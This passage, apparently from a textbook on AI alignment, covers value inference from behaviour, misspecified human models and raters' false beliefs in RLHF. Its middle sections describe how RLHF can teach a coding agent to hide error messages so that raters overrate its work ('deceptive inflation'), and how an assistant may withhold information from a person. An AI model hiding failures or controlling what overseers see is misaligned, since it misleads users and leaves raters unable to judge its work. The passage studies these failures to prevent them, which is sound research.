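The examples in the Deep Value Benchmark fitted two readings of the user equally well, but seeing the user choose after the styles were swapped would have helped to distinguish them. Other ambiguities would remain even if a system knew everything a person would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that any behaviour is compatible with any values, and that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

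### One set of bookings, many sets of values

Armstrong and Mindermann start from the premise that behaviour depends on both a person's values and their way of acting on them. A reward function, R, represents the values. A "planner", p, represents the way of acting, including the person's skill, habits and biases. A planner takes in a reward function and outputs behaviour, so the logistic choice rule is one example. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help.

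They point out that many combinations of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour. Here are four that would explain why the traveller booked short flight B three times and cheap flight A once.

| Explanation | What the traveller wanted | How they choose | Mistakes in four bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rational | B every time | Usually pick the better flight | 1 |
| Fully rational | B on three trips, A on the other | Always pick the better flight | 0 |
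| Anti-rational | A on three trips, B on the other | Always pick the worse flight | 4 |
| No values | Nothing | Follow a fixed habit | None possible |

The last two look absurd, but they fit the bookings as well as the others do. Asking the traveller wouldn't settle the matter, because an answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational traveller who prefers A would say they prefer B. The fully rational explanation is more appealing because it needs no theory of mistakes, but it implies that the former smoker who accepted a cigarette at a party simply wanted to smoke.

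For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour.

A system that guesses someone's values wrongly can serve them badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, without further assumptions, any way of acting has a shortfall under some reward function of at least half the worst possible. Suppose an assistant knows that one of two flights is 2 points better than the other, but not which one. Picking either flight risks losing 2 points. Tossing a coin loses 1 point on average, half the worst possible loss, whichever flight is better.

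### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, which is known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that specifies a planner and a reward function needs only one short extra step to produce the person's behaviour, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The fully rational, anti-rational and no-values explanations need only a description of the behaviour plus a short instruction, such as "give one point for whatever this person does", so they are among the simplest explanations available.

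A reasonable explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious each one is. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. A full account of someone's values would have to say how strongly such irrelevant numbers affect them, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between cultures and within them, so a description of the behaviour doesn't show which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable explanation is longer, but they present this as a conjecture and don't prove it.

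Their case against simplicity doesn't depend entirely on the conjecture. If we reverse the reward function in any reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour, and have the planner reverse it back before acting, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is about as long, but it attributes the opposite values to the person.

The weak point is the claim that the reversed explanation is "about as long" as the original. A common simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its program. If the double reversal added ten bits, the original explanation would be about 1,000 times as probable. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and some languages could make the reversed explanation shorter. The system's inference about what the traveller wants would then depend on which language its designer chose.

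### When the data cannot separate the possibilities

In practice a designer picks a human model, such as the logistic rule, and this rules out most of the strange explanations. But the model may be false, and even if it is correct, several reward functions may fit the data equally well.

The flight example illustrates both problems. Suppose B's shorter journey adds 2.5 points whatever the traveller's priorities, and its extra fare subtracts 0.5 points if they care mostly about time and 3.5 if they care mostly about price. When they pay for themselves, d is 2 or −1, as before. If their employer pays, the fare no longer matters to them, so d is 2.5 in both cases and both hypotheses predict that they will book B 92% of the time. The system's belief would therefore stay at 50% after three bookings of B and one of A, or even after 4,000 bookings.

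Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for whether this kind of ambiguity matters. Consider all the reward functions that would produce the same data, even in unlimited quantities. If they would all lead the system to the same decision, the ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding the following to a reward function never changes which behaviour is best:

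γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Here γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each situation. Suppose γ is 1, and Φ is 5 at a hub airport and 0 elsewhere. The traveller gains 5 points on reaching the hub and loses 5 on leaving it. These cancel out on every connecting trip, so it doesn't matter that the bookings can't show them.

This is a good reply to some worries about ambiguity, but only while circumstances stay the same. Not knowing how the traveller feels about fares does no harm while their employer pays, but it does once they pay for their own holiday. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that the problem is general. Even when the human model is correct, none of the standard ones can guarantee that a learned reward function will still recommend the right behaviour after a change in the discount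 factor or in the probabilities of each action's outcomes.

Suppose a flight is delayed half the time, and a traveller always takes a train worth 2 points instead. They might value an on-time flight at 3 and a delayed one at −1, or they might value both at 1. The flight is worth 1 on average either way, so an observer can't tell which is right, however many of these choices they see. If the airline reduces delays to 10%, the flight is worth 2.6 to someone with the first set of values and still only 1 to someone with the second. An assistant now has to know which set is right to choose between the flight and the train.

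More varied evidence can help. The assistant could observe bookings on routes with different delay rates, or ask how much the traveller minds a delay. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching a perfectly rational person in a wide enough range of environments resolves this kind of ambiguity. It doesn't resolve the ambiguity they describe, because the anti-rational explanation fits the person's behaviour in every environment.

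### When the human model is false

Now suppose the employer pays but the system assumes that the traveller does. The traveller cares mostly about price, and books B 12 times out of 13. The system's odds that time matters most rise to about 250,000 to 1, while a system with the correct assumption would still put the probability at 50%. The false assumption turns the same bookings into overwhelming evidence for the wrong conclusion, and each further booking of B raises those odds further.

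Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors in the human model are harmless, assuming unlimited data. A system that uses the logistic rule is guaranteed to learn a reward function with the correct optimal behaviour if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. If the person behaves in any other way that the rule could fit, the guarantee fails.

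This condition allows people to make mistakes at almost any rate, as long as the best choice remains the most common one. However, it excludes strong habits and biases, such as those of a traveller who prefers A but usually books whichever flight is at the top of the screen. The guarantee also covers only the best behaviour. If the learned reward function has to rank every possible way of behaving correctly, the designer can be wrong only about the value of β, the rationality parameter. If the system assumes perfect rationality, the designer can't make any error at all.

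The standard models are also sensitive to mistakes about the discount factor, which Skalse and Abate find surprising because researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose a traveller turns down a loyalty scheme that costs 3 points now and gives them a flight worth 10 points in a year. If they discount by 10% a month, the flight is worth only about 2.8 points to them today, so turning it down makes sense. A system that assumes they don't discount will infer that the flight is worth less than 3 points. If an airline later offers the same flight immediately for 5 points, the system will wrongly decline it.

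These theorems concern exact agreement. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct result, but they leave the analysis to future work. They have therefore shown that the usual guarantees fail, but not how bad the consequences are.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, measured the consequences of false assumptions about which options a person had. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and the more expensive pack contains fewer peanuts. A shopper notices only that pack, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

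Their experiments used small simulated worlds in which a robot learned from a demonstration of how to cross a grid containing lava. In one of them, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end. The best such path was long and touched lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava without reaching the goal, and had rejected it. As a result, its behaviour earned 0.666 less true reward than it would have with the correct set of options. (In the study's other grids, reaching the goal was worth 2.)

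Freedman and colleagues chose the option sets in those other grids at random. The median loss was zero, because the error usually didn't change the robot's beliefs enough to affect what it did. The worst losses occurred when the person and the robot each considered some options that the other didn't, and only the robot considered the best one. In the extreme case, the person's choice looked like the worst possible one for someone with their values, so the robot moved towards believing the opposite of the truth.

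A designer can detect some of these errors. If the person does something that the robot's model had ruled out, the model's set of options must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on some safe behaviour. The peanut purchase would not reveal an error in this way, because the model already included buying that pack among the shopper's options.

### What the width of a posterior can reveal

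A posterior that stays wide after a lot of data is a useful sign that the data can't separate the hypotheses. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use this idea to infer what a language model, rather than a person, has learned to aim for. They trained language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. They then paired the trained models' responses with those of the original models and treated the trained model's response as the preferred one in each pair. From these pairs they inferred a probability distribution over reward functions, assuming the Bradley–Terry model and a reward equal to a weighted sum of text features.

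The method processes the pairs in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. To test whether the inferred reward was useful, the researchers trained the original model on the posterior's average reward function. With the wide posterior from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the narrower posteriors from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. The posterior was also more uncertain about text unlike its training data. When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, this uncertainty identified the affected responses much better than a toxicity score did.

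A narrow posterior is much weaker evidence that the system has found the right answer. Bou and colleagues compared their five-round method with a single round of inference on a model with about a billion parameters.

| Measure | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the posterior (log-determinant; lower is narrower) | −196 | −897 |
| Preferred response predicted correctly | 76.0% | 75.2% |
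| Separation of toxic from non-toxic text (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The posterior became much narrower, but predictions of the preferred response did not improve. Bou and colleagues interpret the narrowing as better identification of the reward function. However, splitting the same data into rounds would not change the result of an exact Bayesian calculation, just as the order of the traveller's bookings didn't matter. If both versions used the same data, the extra confidence came from the method's approximations.

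They also suggest that a posterior that widens between rounds may indicate conflicting evidence or a false model. This check is sensible, but a posterior can also narrow steadily under a false model, as it did for the traveller whose employer was paying. In the lava example, the false assumption made the robot's beliefs less certain than they should have been. Calculating a posterior's width assumes that the human model is true, so the width can't measure the risk that the model is false. Bou and colleagues could check their answer because they had chosen the true reward themselves, which nobody can do for a person.

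Testing the system's predictions helps only partly. The mistaken system predicts that the traveller will book B about 88% of the time, and the traveller does so 92% of the time. That difference is too small to notice in 13 bookings. The error becomes obvious only when the traveller pays for a trip and books A.

A better safeguard is to have the system consider several human models. Suppose it initially assigns a 50% probability to the employer paying, whatever the traveller's values. Its belief that time matters most is then 66% after the first four bookings, instead of 85%. After 12 bookings of B out of 13, it is 65%, instead of nearly 100%. The bookings don't show whether the traveller chooses B out of impatience or because someone else is paying, so the system remains unsure and has good reason to ask. This works only if the designer has considered that the employer might pay. The designer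 can't include every conceivable human model either, because the anti-rational ones would cancel out whatever the system learned.

### Adding what behaviour leaves out

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning values is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and they often agree. Since the argument also applies to people, they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and propose finding a minimal set to build into AI systems.

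Even weak assumptions about how people choose can rule out some explanations of their behaviour. Assuming that people don't usually choose what they like least rules out the anti-rational traveller. Assuming that a choice someone consistently regrets was probably a mistake makes the cigarette at the party a lapse. A designer who states such assumptions openly lets users object to them, but that doesn't settle disagreements about which assumptions are right. In a study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people disagreed about the rational way to choose between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

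Researchers can give people a known goal, as Knox and colleagues did in their delivery game, to test some assumptions about how people choose. To apply the results to someone's own life, they must also assume that the person makes the same kinds of mistake when pursuing their own values.

Language models may offer another solution, because they have learned much about people from text. A language model would probably infer that a traveller flying to a trade fair may not be paying for the ticket. Its training text also includes many descriptions of people acting against their own interests, so it may have learned many of the assumptions that people share. The designer still makes a normative assumption by treating those common judgements as correct.

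de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, explains how background knowledge can help. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A system that already knows he hates anchovies can infer that he probably made a mistake.

If a language model starts out 90% confident that a traveller cares mostly about price, it should still be 90% confident after any number of trips that an employer paid for. The model may be right about nine travellers in ten, but the bookings give the tenth no way to correct it. De Font-Reaulx similarly doubts that statistics about other people are enough to infer someone's values, because many values depend on personal circumstances and some situations have no precedent.

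His own proposal is to infer some values from others. He is confident that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, although he has never seen how they behave around scorpions, because he knows that people value their health. An ordinary utility function can't support this kind of inference, since it records how much someone values an outcome without recording why. He suggests calculating the value of an outcome o as

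V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes the person cares about

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. The impact of o on another outcome is how much o changes that outcome's expected value, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose being home for the children's bedtime is worth 10 points to a parent and missing it is worth nothing. If the parent thinks a short flight raises the chance of being home in time from 60% to 90%, the flight is worth 3 points as a way to get home for bedtime. When the children are away at camp, it is worth nothing for that purpose. A system that had learned only "prefers short flights" would pay for the faster flight in both cases.

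This approach makes good use of what a system already knows about someone, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. It relies on the plausible but normative assumption that people want whatever they believe will serve their deeper values. It also requires the system to know what the person believes. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking only because they wrongly think it has almost no effect on their health. He leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke or act on what they would want if they knew the facts.

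## What if the person giving feedback is mistaken about the facts?

False beliefs like the smoker's also distort feedback, because people rate what they think an AI system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The evaluators knew what they wanted, but they were watching on video and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

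Such mistakes become more likely as AI systems do more of their work out of sight, such as on websites the user never sees or in logs thousands of lines long.

### How a hidden error earns a high score

Suppose a coding agent has to install software, and the installation fails half the time. The agent can leave error messages on or add an instruction that hides them. The rater sees only the log. If the log contains no error, the rater believes there is a 90% chance that the installation worked and a 10% chance that it failed and the agent hid the error.

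| What happened | What the log contains | True value | Value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation worked | No error | 4 | 3.4 |
| It failed and the error is visible | An error | 0 | 0 |
| It failed and the error is hidden | No error | −2 | 3.4 |

A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because the user will waste time finding out what went wrong. The 3.4 is the average of 4 and −2, weighted by the rater's beliefs.

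If the rater compares a hidden failure with a visible one, the logistic choice rule gives a 97% chance that they prefer the hidden one. If they knew what had happened, the chance would be 12%. An ordinary reward model is trained as if the rater saw everything, so it learns to score hidden failures 3.4 points above visible ones. An agent that leaves errors visible then scores 1.7 on average, although its true average is 2, and one that hides them scores 3.4, although its true average is 1. Training an agent to maximise this score teaches it to hide errors. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the score already matches the rater's judgements.

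### Two ways to look good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem in general. They assume that raters follow the logistic rule but apply it to the average value of everything they think might have happened. They prove that RLHF with unlimited comparisons then favours whichever policy looks best to the rater, provided the same events always look the same. They define two ways this can go wrong.

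"Deceptive inflation" means that an agent looks better than the best policy would, and that the rater overestimates the agent's results by more than the best policy's. The agent that hides errors meets both conditions. The rater never overestimates an agent that leaves errors visible, but overestimates a hidden failure by 5.4 points, or 2.7 points on average over all installations.

"Overjustification" means that the agent makes the rater underestimate it less but gets worse results in the process. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Suppose the coding agent can also produce a detailed log, which proves whether the installation worked, but the user loses one point by reading it. The table compares the trusting rater with a suspicious one, who thinks a log without errors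 means success only 40% of the time.

| What the agent does | True average | Average score, trusting rater | Average score, suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors visible | 2 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Hides errors | 1 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Produces a detailed log | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The suspicious rater teaches the agent to produce detailed logs, which is no better for the user than hiding errors. In this example, no fixed level of suspicion gives ordinary error messages the highest score. Lang and colleagues prove that if the best policy doesn't look best to the rater, the policy RLHF learns instead must show at least one of the two failures. The result also applies to DPO, which learns from the same judgements.

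The trouble arises because the rater doesn't know the agent's policy. They would value a log without errors at 4 if they knew that the agent always leaves errors visible, and at 1 if they knew that it always hides them. The two policies' average scores would then be 2 and 1, matching their true values. Lang and colleagues show that this holds for any ideal Bayesian rater who knows the policy and how the environment works, but they consider such a rater unrealistic.

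### Recovering the true values

A designer who knows what the rater believes may be able to undo the error. Let a be the value of a working installation and b the value of a hidden failure. The comparisons show that a log without errors is worth 3.4 points more to the rater than a visible error, so

0.9a + 0.1b = 3.4

The true values, a = 4 and b = −2, satisfy this equation, but so do a = 2 and b = 16. An agent that accepted the second pair would hide every error, even with a correct model of the rater's beliefs.

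Feedback on detailed logs resolves the question. The rater values a detailed log, relative to an ordinary visible error, at 3 if the installation worked and −1 if it failed. If the burden of reading the log is the same either way, it must be 1, so a is 4 and b is −2.

The general condition concerns the return, G, the total reward for each possible course of events. Let B be a table of the rater's beliefs, with a row for each thing they might observe and a column for each course of events that might have produced it. Feedback reveals only B × G, the average return the rater expects after each observation, up to a constant. A change to G is therefore undetectable if it averages to zero in every row. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for the undetectable changes that some reward function could produce. If zero is the only such change, feedback determines the return up to a constant,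 which is enough to find the best policy.

The paper tests this with simulated raters on two installation tasks, using two sets of beliefs for each. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy all four times, while a version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it three times. The paper attributes one of those successes to luck, because the feedback left some ambiguity. It also constructs a case where a return function that fits the feedback perfectly leads to a worse policy than trying to look good to the rater.

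### From events to features

A rater would struggle to assign a probability to every possible course of events in a long coding task. Lang and Forré think people are more likely to form beliefs about a few features of the result, such as whether the code is simple or contains a security flaw. Their "human belief model" has four parts:

- the features that matter to the person
- an "ontology", which gives λ, the strength with which each feature is really present
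- a "feature belief function", which gives ε, the strength with which the person believes each feature is present, given what they saw
- the set of weights, w, that the person might place on the features, which can include prior knowledge about what people value.

The same weights determine both the true value and the rating:

true value = the sum of λ × w over all features

rating = the sum of ε × w over all features

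The system first looks for weights that explain the ratings. It then applies those weights to the features that are really present.

One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns code with four relevant features. The table shows what the rater believes about four blocks of code, with ratings added for illustration. Block 1 contains a vulnerability (a security flaw) that the rater has missed.

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
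|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Block 1 shows that validity has a weight of 3. Blocks 2 and 3 then give weights of −2 for syntax errors and 1 for simplicity, and block 4 is consistent with these weights. But the rater never noticed a vulnerability, so the weight for vulnerabilities could be anything. The system might even conclude that the rater likes them.

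Now suppose the rater sees a fifth block with the same true features as block 1, notices the vulnerability this time, and rates the block −2. The weight of a vulnerability must therefore be −5. The system can now change its score for block 1 from 3 to −2, even though the rater still doesn't know about the mistake. A system that used the same features but ignored the rater's beliefs would have ratings of 3 and −2 for two apparently identical blocks, and a least-squares fit would score both at 0.5.

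Lang and Forré call a belief model "complete" if it leaves no ambiguity about the true values. A model is sure to be complete if the rater's beliefs about the examples vary enough that weighted sums of them can reproduce the true features of any possible result. Raters can then miss some problems, as long as they sometimes notice each kind. Prior knowledge also helps. In another of the paper's examples, a system needs four ratings to learn which stories a child likes, but only three if it already knows that liking scary stories goes with an equal dislike of moral lessons.

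### Covering a belief model nobody can write down

Nobody has a complete list of the features a rater cares about, so Lang and Forré look for a substitute that doesn't have to match the rater's belief model exactly. Belief model A "covers" belief model B if, for any weights B allows, A has weights that produce the same true values and the same ratings. If a model covers the rater's and is also complete, a system can use it to infer the correct values without knowing the rater's model.

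For example, a designer's model might list two kinds of vulnerability where the rater thinks only of vulnerabilities in general. Giving both kinds the same weight reproduces the rater's values and ratings, so the designer's model covers the rater's. But if raters only notice the first kind, the designer can't determine the weight of the second from the ratings. A covering model therefore leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and sometimes more. The designer could remove the extra ambiguity by requiring the two weights to be equal. Similarly, in an example with a robot hand and a button, Lang and Forré require rotated and mirrored versions of a scene to have the same reward.

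One proposal is to build a covering model from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad range of data. The network's activations when it reads a full record of what happened would stand in for the true features. Its activations when it reads only what the rater saw would stand in for the rater's beliefs. The designer would fit weights that predict the ratings from the activations for what the rater saw, then apply those weights to the activations for the full record. In the installation example, the system would learn from the logs the rater saw but score the agent on the full record, including the instruction that hid the error.

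This would work without anyone identifying the rater's own features, as long as some linear translation from the activations to those features exists and is correct for both the true features and the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré cite research showing that networks represent many human concepts linearly, particularly work on sparse autoencoders, which extract interpretable features from a network's activations.

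The translation is harder for the rater's beliefs. If the rater only lacks information, the network can read exactly what they saw. But a capable network might notice a vulnerability that the rater would overlook in the same code. Lang and Forré suggest getting the network to imitate such blind spots by instructing it to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They acknowledge that an instruction may change what a network writes without changing its activations. For example, other researchers have sometimes been able to tell from a network's activations that a statement is false even as the network asserts it.

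The 2025 paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. The research it cites supports the idea that networks represent human concepts, but offers much less support for the idea that they can reproduce a rater's misunderstandings. Lang and Forré call this second idea their "most precarious" assumption. The main theory also requires direct ratings. If raters give comparisons instead, the system learns scores only up to a constant, and the guarantee of correct values no longer holds for a typical foundation model.

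### Beliefs about what the system can do

Raters may also be wrong about what a system will be able to do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car drives less well than expected, that preference could lead it to take the cliff road and fall.

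In the regret model of preferences that Knox and colleagues proposed, people judge an action against the best available behaviour. Dandekar and colleagues adapt this model so that raters judge the action against the behaviour they expect from the agent. They argue that raters should ideally judge by what the agent can achieve after training, which may be far from perfect.

They also prove a limit on the damage from one wrong belief. Let δ be the difference between the rater's estimate of an action's long-term value and the ideal estimate. Then

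average return after training ≥ best achievable average return − δ / (1 − γ)

If δ is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the agent loses at most 10 points. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps without random error, and that the trained agent follows every preference they give. These conditions are too restrictive for the bound to predict losses in a real system, but the bound shows why errors matter more when later rewards count for more.

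In a simulation, an agent crossed a grid with a goal worth 200 points and cliffs worth -200. The researchers varied how often the agent acted at random and how often a simulated rater assumed it did.

| Random actions the rater assumed | Agent never acts randomly | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
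| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the highest average return in three of the four columns. In the other column, where the agent acted randomly 10% of the time, average return was higher when the rater assumed the agent was perfect.

To see whether such beliefs affect real people, Dandekar and colleagues assigned 259 participants to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive safely and overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash. The third saw no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally along the same route. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car executed it imperfectly, and the other showed more cautious driving.

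The researchers excluded people who failed attention and quality checks, balanced the groups, and analysed 46 participants per group. They averaged each person's answers, using only those the person was extremely confident about. The groups differed overall (p = 0.033). People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

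This is modest evidence that beliefs about a system's abilities change preferences. The videos seemed to change those beliefs, since participants who saw the crash described the car's abilities less favourably. But watching a crash might also make people care more about safety, whatever they think of the car, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limitations and regularly showing them its current behaviour. This would correct the raters' beliefs directly, so the designer would have less need to model them.

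### What if the belief model is wrong?

One objection is that a designer doesn't know what raters believe and has to learn that too. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here, since different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same ratings. A model of raters' beliefs may also go out of date within a month if a single video can change people's answers.

Lang and colleagues reply that a belief model doesn't have to be perfect. They prove that if the true beliefs leave no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. But the size of this second error also depends on how well the feedback distinguishes the possibilities. In the installation example, suppose the designer assumes the rater is 80% sure that a log without errors means success, when the rater is actually 90% sure. The detailed logs still give a = 4,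 but b is now (3.4 − 0.8 × 4) / 0.2, or 1. The system therefore scores a hidden failure above a visible one, and the agent hides errors again. Any assumed figure below 85% has this effect, because the rater gives so little weight to hidden failures that the ratings contain little information about them.

Lang and Forré's covering models are a partial answer, because they allow the designer to be wrong about how raters divide up the world. But the covering itself has to be exact, and Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximate covering to future work.

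Designers can also rely less on modelling beliefs. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap ratings with a smaller number of expensive ones from people who see everything, or letting raters ask the system what it did, though they note that getting reliable answers is an unsolved problem. Beliefs about facts are also easier to check than values. A designer can ask raters how likely they think it is that an installation worked, and compare their answers with what happened. That would have revealed the 90% in this example, but it would be much harder for a task with thousands of steps.

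### When a helpful assistant hides information

In an assistance game, the assistant gains nothing from merely looking good. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies such games when neither player sees everything. In one example, an assistant installs software on a computre where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it. With a log, they run it only when the software works, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its failures.

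Emmons and colleagues found that even an assistant with exactly the right goals can have reasons to interfere with what a person observes, such as conveying something only the assistant knows. Suppose someone asks for a list of available software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on their system. If it can't send a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. A person who knows that the assistant does this learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, but a person who doesn't know may think those versions are unavailable. The assistant doesn't need to hide anything if it can explain freely and the person understands. But explanations take time and people can misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to arise in practice even for assistants that can send text.

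The assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose the person must choose between two computers that are both specialised for ordinary processing, and the assistant must later choose between an ordinary machine and one specialised for graphics. If the assistant makes one of the first two look like a graphics machine, the person's choice will reveal which kind they prefer. The assistant doesn't have this reason to interfere if the two can communicate freely, because the person can state their preference.

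Finally, an assistant may hide information to prevent mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better, so a person who reads the summary values that setting at 4 on average. Under the logistic rule with β = 1, the person chooses correctly 98% of the time with the summary, for an average value of 3.93. With the manual, the person chooses correctly 73% of the time when the better setting is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average value of 3.86. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual and giving only the summary.

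This last result depends on the logistic rule being true. If a person would choose correctly whenever they knew which setting was better, withholding the manual wouldn't help them, and they might need the exact values for a later decision. A mistake in the human model can therefore lead an assistant to withhold information for someone's benefit when doing so doesn't help them.

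## What if people do not know their own values, or the system changes them?

People can be wrong or undecided about what they care about, unlike the raters in the previous section, who were wrong only about what had happened. Someone may book beach holidays for years before noticing that they prefer mountains. An assistant that learned from those bookings then has to work out whether its model of the traveller was wrong all along or the traveller's preferences have changed, possibly because of its own suggestions.

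### Can someone be wrong about what they value?

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that people learn about their own values much as they learn about the world. A person holds beliefs about what they value, and treats felt reward, such as pleasure or disgust, as evidence about those values.

In their example, someone feels disgusted when they imagine eating escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. The dish might conflict with the person's values, or the person might just have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouth. The aversion would cause disgust whether or not the dish conflicts with their values, so it "explains away" the disgust and makes it weak evidence about those values.

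Suppose a person is 50% sure that the dish conflicts with their values. If they had a 90% chance of feeling disgusted when a dish conflicts with their values and a 10% chance when it doesn't, feeling disgusted would raise this belief to 90%. But if the aversion makes those chances 99% and 95%, the belief only rises to 51%, and the person can reasonably try the dish.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agrees that desires shift as people learn and think, but he objects to saying that people "learn" about their values. The word implies that there is a fact to discover and that people's beliefs are getting closer to it, whereas Byrnes doubts that desires converge on anything.

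Wentworth replies that the claim is only that the brain models the world as though the person had values to discover. Whether such values exist is a separate question. He compares values to a computer-generated apple on a television. No real apple exists, but a viewer can still predict that a spot on it will be there in a minute. If half the screen turns blue, the viewer will blame the television. If the screen shows a different apple from then on, the viewer can say that the apple has changed. This view therefore allows for people to misjudge their values and for those values to change.

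This reply leaves no way to tell whether the blue half is a fault or part of the picture, because there is no real apple to compare it with. Suppose someone who loves singing finds it meaningless while they are ill. They could conclude that the illness is distorting their feelings, or that they value singing only when healthy, and both descriptions fit everything they have felt. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling values from mistakes, except that here the person can't solve it by examining their own feelings.

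The two views imply different user models. On Wentworth and Lorell's view, a user model should represent what the traveller values separately from what the traveller believes they value, and should estimate how far to trust each feeling. "I hate trains" then expresses a belief about the traveller's values, which might rest on one childhood journey with a stomach bug. On Byrnes's view, the model should record what the traveller wants now, the date, and how those wants tend to change. It shouldn't include a deeper set of values that the traveller is supposedly heading towards.

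The difference affects how the assistant uses old evidence. It reached 85% confidence that time matters most to the traveller by treating all four bookings as evidence about the same fixed priorities. If those priorities changed before the last booking, when the traveller chose cheap flight A, only that booking counts. An assistant starting again from even odds would then be 14% confident that time matters most.

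### Helping someone who is still finding out

The assistive multi-armed bandit, which Chan and colleagues introduced, is a formal version of helping someone who doesn't yet know what they like. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The human suggests an arm, based on the arms and rewards so far.
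2. The robot sees the suggestion and chooses an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the robot chose and receives the reward.

The robot never sees the rewards, so it has to infer them from what the human suggests next. The aim is to minimise regret, the total reward lost compared with choosing the best arm every time.

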